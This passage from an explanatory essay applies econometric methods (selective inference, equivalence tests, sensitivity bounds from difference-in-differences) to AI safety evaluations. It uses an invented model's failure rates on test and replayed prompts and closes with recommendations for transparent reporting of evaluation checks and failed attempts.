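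Kivaranovic and Leeb proved that intervals of this kind have infinite expected length whenever the truncated range is bounded above or below, a result that *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals* (2020) summarises. The developer's range is bounded on both sides, so the result applies. The interval can still be short with high probability, as *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (2018) points out. A small share of near misses makes the average infinite.

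Conditional bounds are more useful after a release gate, where ordinary bounds fail. Suppose the developer publishes only if A is 2% or lower. If A is 1.5%, the correction raises the 95% upper bound from 2.0% to 2.2%, and if A is 1.8%, it raises the bound from 2.3% to 3.3%. The correction is larger for scores just under the threshold, which are the least trustworthy.

The calculation needs a rule, which developers who decide by judgement don't have. Economists have a similar problem with analyses they add after seeing the data. Sarfati and Vilfort (2026), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, ask researchers to state which results would have led them to report the extra analysis, and to publish a corrected interval beside the ordinary one. For a study of sleep among poor workers in Chennai, they reconstructed three plausible versions of such a rule from the researchers' own explanations. The correction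 ranged from none to an economically meaningful change, depending on the version and the data. If researchers can describe the rule only for results near the one they got, the corrected interval is still valid but less precise.

No correction is necessary when the decision to report an estimate had nothing to do with its error. For example, the decision might have depended on a pilot study of different people, or on a new statistical method that happened to appear. The same applies if a developer reruns an evaluation because a server failed, but not if they rerun it because the score looked wrong.

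### Making the developer show that the gap is small

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, as RISED's interval rule does. The developer sets the largest gap it considers acceptable, called the margin, and the evaluation passes only if the data show that the gap is smaller than this margin.

With a margin of 2 points, the developer runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to reject a gap of 2 points or more and the other to reject a gap of −2 points or less. Both tests succeed if the interval from 1.645 standard errors below the measured gap D to 1.645 above it lies between −2 and 2 points, so D must be within 0.85 points of zero. The evaluation with D at −0.5 passes. If the true deployment rate is 4%, the evaluation passes at most 5% of the time, compared with 42% under the ordinary check.

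With this approach, about 23% of sound evaluations fail, up from 5%. Reducing that to 10% would take about 720 replayed prompts instead of 500. With a margin of 1 point, even unlimited replayed prompts could not reduce failures to 10%, because the error in A alone is too large. If the two rates are equal, the ordinary interval stays valid after a pass, because the pass region is still an interval centred on zero.

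Reversing the test can change what a study seems to establish. In *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023), Dette and Schumann reanalyse data from Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004). They conclude that the estimated effects may simply reflect differences in trends that the traditional checks could not detect.

The margin is the weak point because it can't be derived from the statistics. *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Design* (2021) suggests reporting the range of gaps consistent with the data and letting readers judge. Here, the developer would publish the smallest margin at which the evaluation would have passed, 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.70, or about 1.65 points. A reader concerned about a one-point gap could then see that the data don't rule it out.

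Passing an equivalence test shows only that the gap is probably below 2 percentage points, so an upper bound on the deployment rate has to include that margin. The upper bound on the test rate averages about 2.5%, and adding 2 points gives 4.5%, which covers a true deployment rate of 4%. This bound is very conservative if the true rate is 2%, and the margin has to be added for every evaluation that passes.

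### Bounds for a range of assumptions

The developer could also stop assuming the gap is zero and calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed this approach for the economic studies described earlier. The researcher assumes that the violation after treatment is at most M̄ times the largest violation seen before it, then computes an interval that accounts for both that possible violation and the random error in measuring the earlier one. Another version limits how much a trend's slope can change.

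Applied to the running example, the visible violation is the gap between test prompts and replayed prompts, which come from past use. The invisible one is the gap between test prompts and future use. M̄ = 0 is the original assumption that there is no gap. M̄ = 1 allows future use to differ from the test as much as past use did. With A at 2.1%, B at 2.6% and the standard errors held at 0.31 and 0.63 points, the 95% upper bounds are:

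| M̄ | Upper bound on the future failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 5.2% |

In *An Honest Approach to Parallel Trends* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, Rambachan and Roth suggest reporting the "breakdown" value, the point at which the conclusion no longer holds. If the developer will release the model only when the bound is 4% or lower, the breakdown value of M̄ is about 1.2. The conclusion holds if future users differ from the test about as much as past users did, but not if they differ 1.5 times as much.

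This method addresses the undetected violation directly, and it doesn't require a check, so it need not introduce selection. It is also useful when a check fails. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that researchers who find diverging trends may still want to learn something about the effect, and a pass/fail rule leaves them with nothing to report. The method can't determine M̄, because the data don't show how different future users will be.

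Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, object that the multiple may not be meaningful when the visible violation is large. A researcher who expected two groups to develop alike and finds that they didn't no longer has a reason to compare them. Mikhaeil and Harshaw therefore assume that if the earlier violation is below a threshold, the later one is no worse. Above the threshold they assume nothing about the later violation, and the researcher reports no interval. This assumption makes a preliminary check necessary. They prove that their intervals keep their coverage in large samples after a pass, provided the true violation is not too close to the threshold.

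Mikhaeil and Harshaw demonstrate this with a reform in Vietnam that abolished some district councils. They reported intervals for two outcomes, cultural and educational programmes and tap water, because the earlier trends were similar enough. Both intervals were wider than the usual ones and included zero. They gave no interval for a third outcome, the presence of agricultural centres, because the trends had diverged too much.

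This reasoning applies fairly well to AI evaluations. If replayed prompts produced ten times as many failures as test prompts, a developer would do better to discard the test set than to publish a very wide bound. The allowance for bias also grows as the researcher extrapolates further. If each of five later periods can add a new violation as large as the biggest one seen before, the allowance for the average over those periods is three times that violation. A bound for the first month of deployment is therefore less informative about the fifth.

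### Estimating from replayed prompts alone

The bound for M̄ = 1 is the upper bound computed from B, which the developer could have reported from the start, with no check. B's interval has the stated coverage whether or not the test prompts resemble deployment, so reporting B avoids both dangers as long as the replay is faithful and the grader is right. Coverage stays at 95% even at the gaps where switching between A and B gave the worst coverage.

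The drawback is lower precision, because B's standard error is twice A's. The table compares the options by their 95% upper bound, averaged over all evaluations before any selection.

| What the developer reports | Average bound if deployment rate is 2% | Average bound if deployment rate is 4% | Sound evaluations withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, after the ordinary check | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| A from half the test prompts | 2.7% | 2.7% | 5% |
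| Residualised estimate | 2.5% | 2.9% | 5% |
| A plus a 2-point margin, after an equivalence test | 4.5% | 4.5% | 23% |
| B alone | 3.0% | 5.4% | None |

Only the last two options remain valid when the risk has doubled, and B gives the lower of the two bounds when it has not. B's bound would still be lower with a different margin, because an evaluation can pass only if the margin is more than 1.645 standard errors of D, which is already more than B's bound adds to B. So a developer that can estimate the deployment rate from replayed prompts should usually do so, and spend any extra effort on replaying more prompts. With 2,000 replayed prompts, B would be as precise as A.

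The test set is still useful because it can include dangerous requests that rarely occur in ordinary traffic, and because developers can run it on models for which nobody has replayed any conversations. In the second case, an equivalence test makes more sense, as a way to establish once that the test set is a fair substitute for replayed conversations. The developer then has to assume that the gap between the two will be similar for the next model.

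### What a report should state

Readers need to know every check the developer ran, including informal reviews, and what would have counted as a failure. A developer that runs ten checks and mentions one may be withholding sound results far more often than readers would guess. If someone had to judge whether a check was passed, the developer can report who that was and whether they had seen the risk estimate.

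A developer that reports passing a check should also report the check's power to detect a specific violation. For example, the report could state that the check had a 58% chance of rejecting if the deployment rate was 4%, and a 23% chance if it was 3%. Readers can then combine the pass with their own view of how likely those rates were. Existing reporting standards cover whether the developer fixed its conditions in advance, which protects against cut-offs chosen to suit the results but doesn't show what the conditions could detect. The report should also name the violations that the check could not detect with any amount of data, such as a grader that misses the same failures in both sets.

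A report should give the risk estimate alongside the estimate from the data closest to deployment, even if the second is less precise. For the invented model, the risk estimate was 2.1%, with an upper bound of 2.6%, while replayed prompts gave 2.6%, with an upper bound of 3.6%. Readers who see only the first estimate will get a different impression from those who see both.

Finally, the report should give the number of attempts and the estimates from those that failed. Suppose the developer's first evaluation failed the check because A was 2.9% and B was 1.2%, and the second passed. Over both attempts, the model failed on 100 of 4,000 test prompts (2.5%) and 19 of 1,000 replayed prompts (1.9%). These figures use twice as much data as the published 2.1%, and nobody selected them for agreeing with each other. If the developer changed the model or the test set between attempts, the results can't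 simply be added together, and the report must state what changed and whether the developer decided on the change after seeing which prompts had failed.
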